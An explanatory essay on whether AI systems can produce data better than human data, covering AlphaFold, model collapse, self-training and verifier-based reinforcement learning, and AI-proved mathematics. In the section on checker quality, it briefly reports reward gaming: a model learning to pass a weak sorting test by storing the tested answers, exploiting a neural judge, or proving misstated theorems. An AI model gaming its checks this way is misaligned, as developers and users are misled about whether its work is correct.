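AlphaFold 2 was a side project at Google DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs, the company that grew out of it, has since raised more than $2.5 billion, and rivals have raised hundreds of millions each. Yet couteiral argues that later models have brought only marginal improvements. AlphaFold 3 can do more kinds of tasks than AlphaFold 2, but scientists can't trust it in the same way.

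A shortage of data is one possible reason. The Protein Data Bank has grown by around 70% in eight years, from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to about 240,000 now, and many of the additions are near copies of proteins already there. Computing power is probably not the limit, since couteiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost only about $80,000 today.

But couteiral doubts that data are the main problem, partly because companies with so much money could pay for more, and reports that Hassabis doesn't think so either. Couteiral instead blames dependence on coevolution. Two parts of one protein evolve together, and two proteins that work as a pair also do, though less strongly. A drug made in a laboratory has no evolutionary history. A model can't just compare it with similar drugs either, because tiny changes can have large effects. In one series of compounds, adding a single carbon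 atom with its hydrogens changed the drug's potency 250-fold.

Antibodies don't fit this explanation easily. The body shuffles and mutates their genes to make them as varied as possible, so coevolution reveals little about how they attach to a target. Even so, four companies have independently reported success rates in designing antibodies that range from just under 10% to somewhat above it. According to couteiral, this works because designers usually change only a few loops of the antibody. AlphaFold 3 seems to have learned enough physics to pick the best of a small number of arrangements, even if it can't search a vast number without evolutionary clues.

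The two explanations for the slowdown overlap, because coevolution is a pattern in data that nature produced and biologists recorded. If models have already extracted most of the information in that pattern, they have run short of one kind of data, and more structures of the same proteins won't replace it. In the terms Forethought borrows from Bradley, this is a shortage of coverage more than quantity. couteiral proposes building more physics into the models and measuring what the evolutionary record doesn't contain.

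OpenBind, a project at Britain's national synchrotron, aims at full scale to measure roughly 2,000 structures a week of proteins with small molecules attached, along with how strongly the molecules bind. At that rate, it would add about 100,000 structures a year, as many as the Protein Data Bank has gained since 2018. Money can therefore buy the missing data, but the laboratory work will still take years.

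### What IsoDDE adds to the dispute

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 called IsoDDE in February. The company acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 struggled with structures unlike those in its training data. In a test of this weakness, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar proteins and small molecules. It also produced 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions for antibodies. Its estimates of how strongly drugs bind were more accurate than those of the physics-based methods that chemists had regarded as the standard, even though those methods start from a measured structure and IsoDDE doesn't.

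IsoDDE also found a hidden pocket on cereblon from the protein's sequence alone. For 15 years, scientists had believed that drugs could act on cereblon mainly through one other pocket, until an experiment revealed this one. Although IsoDDE rediscovered a known pocket, its success suggests that scientists could sometimes use predictions to decide where to look before they do an experiment.

Experts disagree about how big an advance this is. It feels like "AlphaFold 3.5" to couteiral. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it a major advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4. He was most impressed by the results on unfamiliar molecules, which he thinks must have required something new.

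Experts also disagree about what caused the improvement, which matters more for the question of superhuman data. Isomorphic's director of machine learning says the company uses public data, synthetic data and data that it tries to license. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that outsiders can't tell how much private structures from industry contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the rival model Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data.

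If Corso is right, public data still contains a good deal of information that AlphaFold 3 didn't use and that better methods can extract. If private measurements explain most of the gain, IsoDDE would instead be evidence that progress depends on new experiments. Isomorphic has published too little to settle the question, and both explanations could be partly true.

### Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?

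A fairly cheap model transformed structural biology, but the same hasn't happened across science. One possible reason is that measurements lack the explanations found in text. People who write about the world have already made some sense of it, so a language model learns from their explanations as well as their observations. At the edge of a science, measurements are also often scarce.

By one count, AlphaFold 2 had about 0.4 pieces of training data for each parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Its designers made up for this by building in knowledge about proteins. They knew that coevolution reveals which parts of a protein touch, so they gave the network related sequences to compare. They also had it track every pair of amino acids, because a protein's shape depends on how its parts act on one another. AlphaFold 3 needed less built-in knowledge, partly because AlphaFold's predictions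 had greatly enlarged the training set.

On this view, other sciences need people who understand both the subject and neural network design, and such people are rare. More data alone may not be enough, because a network can predict well without learning the underlying law, as Vafa and colleagues' planetary model did. AI agents that write software may make it easier for small groups of experts to build specialised models.

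Protein structure was also an unusually convenient problem. It had a large public archive, a definite answer for most proteins, and a blind test every two years that showed which methods worked. Evolution had also left clues to structure in millions of sequences. The closely related problem of finding the steps by which a chain folds lacks most of these advantages. Biologists have observed very few of these pathways. As couteiral points out, the order of the steps left no trace in the sequences, so even a billion more sequences wouldn't reveal it.

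## What can a model learn from its own output without an outside check?

AlphaFold's predictions made useful training data partly because each one started from the sequence of a real protein. A language model that writes its own problems and answers may have no such outside input. If it could still keep improving by training on its own output, it would never need better data from anyone else.

The main objection is that a closed loop creates no information. In *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data*, a letter to Nature Biotechnology, Listgarten (2024) compares feeding a model's output directly back into the same model to building a perpetual motion machine. She quotes a colleague in computer vision who says that a few times a year, doctors with fewer than 2,000 MRI scans ask whether a generative model could make more. A model trained on those scans could produce a million new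 ones, but they would contain no information about disease that wasn't in the originals.

Listgarten allows several exceptions. One model can help another if the two hold different information. People can add their own knowledge, for example by including rotated copies of protein structures to teach a model that a rotated protein is still the same protein. An outside procedure can also filter the output. The writer Gwern calculates in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that a person who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds at most 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Listgarten advises asking anyone who recommends synthetic data where the new information comes from.

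### The data processing inequality

The theorem behind this objection is the data processing inequality. It applies when some fact about the world, *W*, influences data *X*, and someone then produces *Y* from *X* without looking at *W* again. In that case

*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In words, processing data can't make it more informative about its source.

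Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment points to the right one 90% of the time. Its result provides about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. A model then summarises the result but gets it backwards 10% of the time. The summary names the right theory 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so it provides only 0.32 bits. Even a thousand perfect summaries together would provide only the original 0.53 bits, so someone has to do another experiment to learn more.

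### How models collapse

Each round of copying can also lose information, and the losses add up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a text, and a model learns that frequency exactly. If the model then writes 100 words, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, a model trained only on those 100 words will give it a probability of zero, so neither that model nor its successors will ever use it. Common words can disappear in the same way, though it usually takes longer, and eventually only one word is left.

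Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early model collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that each generation is trained on only a finite sample. Collapse can also be partly due to a model being too simple to represent the data, or to training that doesn't find the best fit.

In one experiment, researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then produced an artificial copy of the dataset by reading each passage and predicting the next 64 tokens. The researchers trained another model on that copy and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well. They produced more of the text that the original model was likely to produce, along with some strange passages that it would never have produced. In a second version, each generation also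 received a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. However, those models trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the comparison isn't exact.

### A bell curve fitted 100 times

Fitting a bell curve to 100 measurements means estimating their mean and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. You can then draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, discard the original measurements and fit a new curve to the new points.

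The usual fit slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the points than the true mean does. With *n* points, the expected estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, note. With 100 points, that is 99%. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is

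0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37% of the original.

Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The average variance across runs then stays constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. The average stays constant because a few runs with very large variances offset the many whose variances shrink. Repeatedly betting half your money on a coin toss has the same effect. You break even on average, but one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of what you had.

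Suresh and colleagues also found that collapse is slow when samples are large. A model that fits a bell curve takes roughly as many rounds to collapse as there are points in each sample. For a model that copies word frequencies, their formula implies that a word that appeared 10 times in the original text has about an 18% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while one that appeared 1,000 times is almost certain to survive. Over a few rounds of training on synthetic data, this kind of collapse would therefore do little damage to common knowledge but could remove rare facts.

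### What happens when the original data are kept

In the bell curve example, each generation's data replace the last generation's. Developers have no reason to throw away their original data, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of keeping it (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). They trained series of small language models, starting with 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. When each model learned only from the previous model's stories, predictions of the original stories got worse every round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, predictions stayed as good or improved.

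The performance of a model that generates molecular shapes also held steady when data accumulated. An image generator's error still rose, though much more slowly than when new images replaced old ones, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces it generated.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table shows the expected error after different numbers of rounds, with the first model's error set to 1. In the middle column, each round uses only new synthetic data, but the dataset grows as fast as it would if earlier data were kept.

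| Rounds | Replace old data | Replace it with ever larger datasets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

If every batch of data is kept, the batch added in round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the data. The squared error it causes is therefore proportional to 1/*i*², and the total squared error stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

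This shows that models don't have to get steadily worse, but it doesn't show that they can get better. The error in the last column never falls below 1, so in this calculation a model gains nothing from a thousand rounds of its own output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives a similar result for estimating the mean of a bell curve. If the synthetic dataset doubles in size each round, the final error is twice what the real data alone would give. With unlimited synthetic data, the two errors are equal.

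New real data can bring the error down. Turgeman and Tirer studied a bell curve fitted to an accumulating mixture of real and synthetic points, without labels to tell them apart. This resembles collecting text from a web that contains a lot of AI writing. They prove that any fixed share of real data in each batch, however small, is eventually enough to recover the true curve. The share can even fall to zero if it falls slowly enough. With batches of equal size and a real share of *s*ₜ in round *t*, the sum of *s*ₜ/*t* over all rounds must be infinite. A share of 1/ln *t* (about 11% in round 10,000) meets this condition, but a share of 1/√*t* (1% in the same round) doesn't. Recovery becomes very slow when most of each batch is synthetic, so finding and removing synthetic data can still help.

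*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two results are compatible, because a model's error can stop falling without growing indefinitely. Gwern argues that the collapse experiments don't apply to real training, since no developer discards all its real data and trains only on random model output. However, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that collapse also occurs beyond toy models, in larger language models repeatedly trained on their own text.

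### Zenil's argument

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that closed self-training must degenerate, and that superintelligence is therefore not near unless AI systems add other methods. The argument describes the training data in round *t* as a mixture:

*P*′ₜ = *α*ₜ*P* + (1 − *α*ₜ)*Q*ₜ

Here *P* is the distribution of authentic data, such as everything people have written, *Q*ₜ is the distribution of the current model's output, and *α*ₜ is the share of new authentic data. Zenil assumes that this share falls to zero as the system becomes more independent, that each round uses a finite sample, and that training makes the next model imitate the mixture as closely as it can.

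A model trained without authentic data loses variety each round, as the bell curve does, if it is flexible enough to overfit its sample. As the share of authentic data falls towards zero, random errors also shift the model's average output, and there is less real data to correct it. Zenil argues that a group of models learning from one another's output would deteriorate in the same way, because any mistakes they shared would remain.

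Zenil also proves that if the authentic share stays above zero, a model able to represent any mixture will converge on *P*. With a constant share of 5%, for example, the first model's contribution falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, after 100 rounds. Turgeman and Tirer's result shows that even a share that falls to zero doesn't always cause degeneration. Their bell curve is fitted to all the earlier data as well as each new batch, so errors in each new batch matter less and less. Zenil's model, by contrast, learns only from the current mixture and makes errors of the same typical size every round.

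A bigger difficulty in applying the theorems to superhuman AI is that their target is *P*, so they measure how far a model has moved from authentic data. A model that writes nonsense has moved away from human writing, but so has one that writes better proofs than any person. The theorems show that imitating raw output won't produce the second kind of model. We can conclude less from them about a system that selects its best output before learning from it, since the selected examples no longer follow the distribution *Q*ₜ.

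Zenil considers one kind of selection and exempts systems with a perfect verifier, such as the rules of a game. Zenil thinks no such verifier exists for open-ended subjects, because a learned judge would degenerate along with the model, and a model would find ways to pass a crude test without doing the task well. Zenil does not prove this part of the argument, and how well imperfect judges work is partly an empirical question.

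### What the inequality leaves out

Under the data processing inequality, everything that follows from the data counts as already known. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position. By this measure, a grandmaster has no more information about the game than a beginner with the rulebook. But finding the best move takes calculation, and in most positions the full calculation is far too long for any computer.

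Gwern points out that a language model can learn to play fairly good fast chess, without searching ahead, by training on games played by the chess program Stockfish. Those games contain no information beyond what the rules imply, but they contain the results of a great deal of computation, which the model no longer has to repeat. The same is true when a model trains on the conclusions of its own long calculations.

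Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners with limited computing power. Imagine sending someone a dataset in compressed form. You first send a program that predicts the data, and then whatever extra information they need to reconstruct the data exactly. The program has to run within a time limit *T*. The best program *P* is the one that minimises the total length in bits:

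|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average length of the extra information for data *X*. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the structure that a learner can extract within the time limit. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

A string of alternating zeros and ones has low entropy and low epiplexity. A record of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. The distinction matters most for data that only look random. A cryptographic program can turn a secret 256-bit key into a million bits. Someone with unlimited time could work out the key, so by the traditional measure the output contains only 256 bits of information. To anyone with realistic computing power, it looks like a million bits of noise with nothing to learn.

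Other simple programs produce data that a model can learn from. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They tested three rules separately, applying each one 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and training language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models learned the pattern quickly because it was simple. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so running a program for longer doesn't guarantee that its output will be worth learning from.

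Even the order of the data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as usual, with the final position at the end, and others on the same games with the final position first. Working back from a position to the moves that led to it is harder, and the second group made worse predictions. But with enough computing power, the second group also learned more structure, probably because the task required a better understanding of the board.

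This helps explain how AlphaZero could learn so much about chess starting from little more than the rules. It is less reassuring about a language model's guesses in chemistry. An exact rule produced every example in the cellular automaton experiment, but a model doesn't run the laws of chemistry to produce its guesses about reactions, so those guesses may contain plenty of learnable structure that is wrong. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, not whether that structure is true or useful for a particular task.

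### Thinking longer and remembering the answer

A model can benefit from extra computation without any new data, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reasoned for longer about the outcomes of machine-learning experiments. Developers can make some such gains permanent by training the model on its own conclusions. The improved model can then spend its reasoning time on harder problems.

Huang and Block (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of process sharpening. They accept that a model can't create information it doesn't already have. But models are often better at judging answers than at producing them, so a model can generate many attempts, pick the ones it rates highest and learn to produce answers like those on the first try. In effect, its weights store the result of a search that takes a lot of computation.

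The simplest version works only if good answers already appear among the attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, but one that succeeds once in a billion tries almost certainly won't. Huang and Block find that reinforcement learning can partly overcome this limit, because the model explores as it learns and can reach answers its original version would almost never have produced.

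### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Without an outside check, a model needs another way to decide which of its attempts are best. One method, called self-consistency, is to answer the same question many times and choose the most common answer. Like the vote among weak chess players, this cancels random mistakes. Developers can also use the vote as a reward, training the model to give that answer more often. Another method rewards answers that the model gives with high confidence.

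He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared many such methods and found that all of them push a model towards the answers it was already most likely to give. This helps when those answers are right and does harm when they are wrong.

Consider a model that faces two kinds of question. On ordinary questions, it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and its mistakes vary. On misleading ones, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. If training pushes it all the way to its favourite answers, it will score 100% on ordinary questions and zero on misleading ones:

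| Share of ordinary questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 30% |

In this example, the score levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right from the start, and more rounds of voting can't raise it further.

In their experiments, He et al. found a similar limit. Performance rose at first and later fell with every method they tried. The timing of the fall depended mainly on what the model knew at the start, and less on engineering choices. The number of training steps before collapse was also a good predictor of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

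Training on the model's own votes worked better on small, specialised sets of problems, where it avoided collapse even when all the model's most common initial answers were wrong. The two-question example can't explain this because it treats each question separately, while training on one problem can change how a model reasons about others. Based on these results, He and colleagues think these rewards are useful for adapting a model to a particular set of problems, but not for improving it indefinitely.

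Models can also write their own questions. In R-Zero, a system described by He and colleagues, one model sets problems for another and gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. This keeps the problems at a suitable difficulty, but the solver still decides by its own votes which answers count as correct. The data can also become unbalanced. The survey of self-improvement describes models that keep producing successful examples of easy tasks but few or none of hard ones, so they practise mostly what they can already do.

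*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned all it can from its own signals, further training acts like repeated self-distillation, which gradually narrows the range of solutions the model can represent.

He and colleagues found early signs of a way past this limit. For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a model can substitute its solution back into an equation and see whether the two sides match. In their tests of self-verification, performance kept improving without the later fall. The model still did the checking itself, but whether an equation balances doesn't depend on how confident the model is or how often it gave the same answer.

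## What changes when answers can be checked automatically?

Substituting a solution back into an equation is about the simplest automatic check. The rules of Go, the tests that come with a programming exercise and proof checkers verify results on harder problems. Developers use all of these checks for reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems and learns from the attempts that pass, often moving on to harder ones.

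When answers can be checked automatically, a model can produce superhuman training data even if it only occasionally outperforms people, as long as the verifier can identify those successes. The verifier also keeps most errors out of the training data, so model collapse is a much smaller danger than for a model that learns from its unfiltered output.

### Go without human games

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program trained without human games. It was given the rules, began by playing at random, and trained only by playing against itself.

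For any position, its neural network gave a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, spending more of them on moves that were turning out well. The share of simulations that went to each move, π, was usually a better guide than the network's first guess. When the game ended, the rules gave the actual result *z*, either −1 or +1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

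(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first term is the squared error in the network's forecast of the result. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The rules of the game determine the winner, even when two copies of the program share a misjudgement about a position. The second term, summed over all possible moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's, so minimizing it is the distillation step.

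After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's best professionals. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. It was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

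AlphaGo Zero still relied on searching through possible moves during the game. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with this search and 3,055 without it, so the network had learned only part of what the search could find.

Its successor, AlphaZero, used almost the same method for chess and shogi. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

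Self-play also always gives a program an opponent about as strong as itself, so it wins roughly half its games and always has something to learn from. In mathematics, problems of the right difficulty don't arise automatically.

### The loop in language models

A language model has to start from pretraining, because an untrained model would produce random text, which would almost never contain a correct proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained a model on 14.8 trillion tokens, then trained a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

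The model tried each problem several times. In mathematics, a program compared its final answer with the known one, and in coding, it ran the model's code on tests. Each attempt then got a score relative to the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

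On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its own steps, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. The text was often hard to read and sometimes switched languages. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network as the judge, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

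People still had to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having one model set programming puzzles and solve them. For a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the puzzle may be to predict the output for an input of 5, to find an input that gives 13, or to work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. In each case, a computer can check the answer by running the code. R-Zero, by contrast, relies on votes among the solver's own answers.

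The model was rewarded for setting puzzles that were hard but possible to solve. Its reward for each puzzle was 1 minus the fraction of attempts that solved it, or 0 if none did, so a puzzle solved in 2 of 8 attempts earned 0.75.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 5 percentage points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests, although its final stage of training used only code. Its average across both was slightly higher than that of similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more. "Zero" describes only that final stage, since the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code.

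### How good does the checker have to be?

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right 10% of the time, 1,000 attempts give 100 right answers and 900 wrong ones, of which 9 pass. Of the 109 answers the developer keeps, 92% are right.

On harder problems, the model might be right only 0.1% of the time. To get 100 right answers, it now has to make 100,000 attempts, and 999 of the 99,900 wrong answers pass as well. The checker is exactly as accurate as before, but only 9% of the kept answers are right. In general, if the model is right with probability *p* and the checker passes a share *f* of wrong answers, the share of kept answers that are right is

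*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| How often the model is right | Kept answers that are right, if 1% of wrong ones pass | Kept answers that are right, if 0.01% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

Checker quality therefore matters most on problems the model can barely solve, which is where any superhuman examples would come from. Developers can make accepted answers more likely to be correct by starting with problems the model solves fairly often and moving to harder ones as it improves. They can also require two checkers to accept each answer. If each checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, both would accept only 0.01%, but only if their mistakes are independent.

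The calculation treats the checker's mistakes as random, but during training they aren't. For example, an exercise might ask for a program that can sort any list, then test it on only five lists. A program that just stores the five sorted lists will pass. Once training rewards one such program, the model produces more like it, so a checker that let through 1% of wrong answers at the start may soon let through far more.

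Proof checkers come closest to perfect, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Most of the AI mathematics of 2026 that computers have checked is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. But Lean checks the theorem as typed, which may not be the one the person meant. If you ask for whole numbers with *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ and forget to require that they be positive, setting all three to zero is a valid answer.

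This happens in practice. Left to Solve, a website where people put AI agents to work on open problems, counted 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that the site's own records include valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. There was a similar mismatch with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's models solved it in September, but a Cambridge team found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The team's leader still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

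For one important theorem, mathematicians can check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The statement may be only a few lines long, even if the proof runs to thousands of pages. Nobody can do this for each of a million training problems, so in a loop that runs without people, translating the problems correctly into formal language may be harder than checking the proofs.

### Does this training add new abilities?

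A model learns only from attempts that its current version can produce, so reinforcement learning might just make it more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing "base" models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

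1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Half the problems are moderately hard and half are very hard. The base model solves the moderate ones 40% of the time and the very hard ones 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the moderate problems to 90% but lowers it to zero on the very hard ones, because the model settles on one style of solution that never works on them.

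| | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were reaching correct answers by lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest arithmetic word problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model already assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. But distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, produced a model that could solve problems its base version could not.

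They worked with fairly small models and left open whether much more training would change the result. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia soon argued that it would. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code, and tried to keep it from settling too early on one kind of answer. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, they saw the same narrowing that Yue's team had seen.

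In reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models can go beyond their base versions if they train on a curriculum. Simple arithmetic shows why the order of problems might matter. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so training that starts with this problem will almost never produce a success to learn from. If training on one-step problems first raises the model's accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 73% of the time.

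In that example, each stage only brings out an ability that the base model showed once in a hundred tries, yet the trained model can do something the base model would practically never do. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, as Yue's team acknowledge. How far a chain of such steps can go matters more for superhuman AI, and experiments with small models on school competition problems can't show that.

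### Hundreds of open problems

Mathematics in 2026 is a much more direct test, because nobody could have trained a model on solutions that didn't exist. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The 372 problems include 90 of the 500 that AI systems ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics.

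*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model did most of this from a single prompt, using about as much computing power per solution as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, not counting failed attempts. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so if each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about eleven times higher, though still low compared with a mathematician's salary.

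The model solved only about 9% of the problems, so checking matters a great deal. If it had written a convincing wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 others, a referee who missed 1% of them would have let through 36 false results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems with a computer-checked proof, about a third of those claimed as solved, while Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and repaired 14 others. Repairs on this scale are normal in advanced mathematics.

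The most celebrated result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. That depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip, and the hypothesis puts them on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge that narrows along the strip's length. The model ruled them out in the outer eighth on each side. The formal statement is nine lines long, so people can easily see that it's the right one.

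Much of the work seems to have combined existing ideas. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two known methods compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", along with two papers that use it (Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026)). As with Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, the pieces were already in print. But Swanson's hypothesis needed a clinical trial, whereas the model could complete its mathematical work by writing a proof.

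### Waves, spheres and counterexamples

Twelve days after that release, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. A wave can focus very sharply, but the conjecture implies that it can't stay that way for long. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) reports that the models proved it in every dimension by introducing a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room you need to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

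Then, in six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). The conjecture was, roughly, that any four-dimensional space that can be continuously stretched into a sphere can also be reshaped into one smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible, and proved the main result in Lean.

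An exotic sphere is a counterexample, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Some people had suspected it was, because a computer can try a huge number of candidates and needs only one that works. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, at 78 out of 372.

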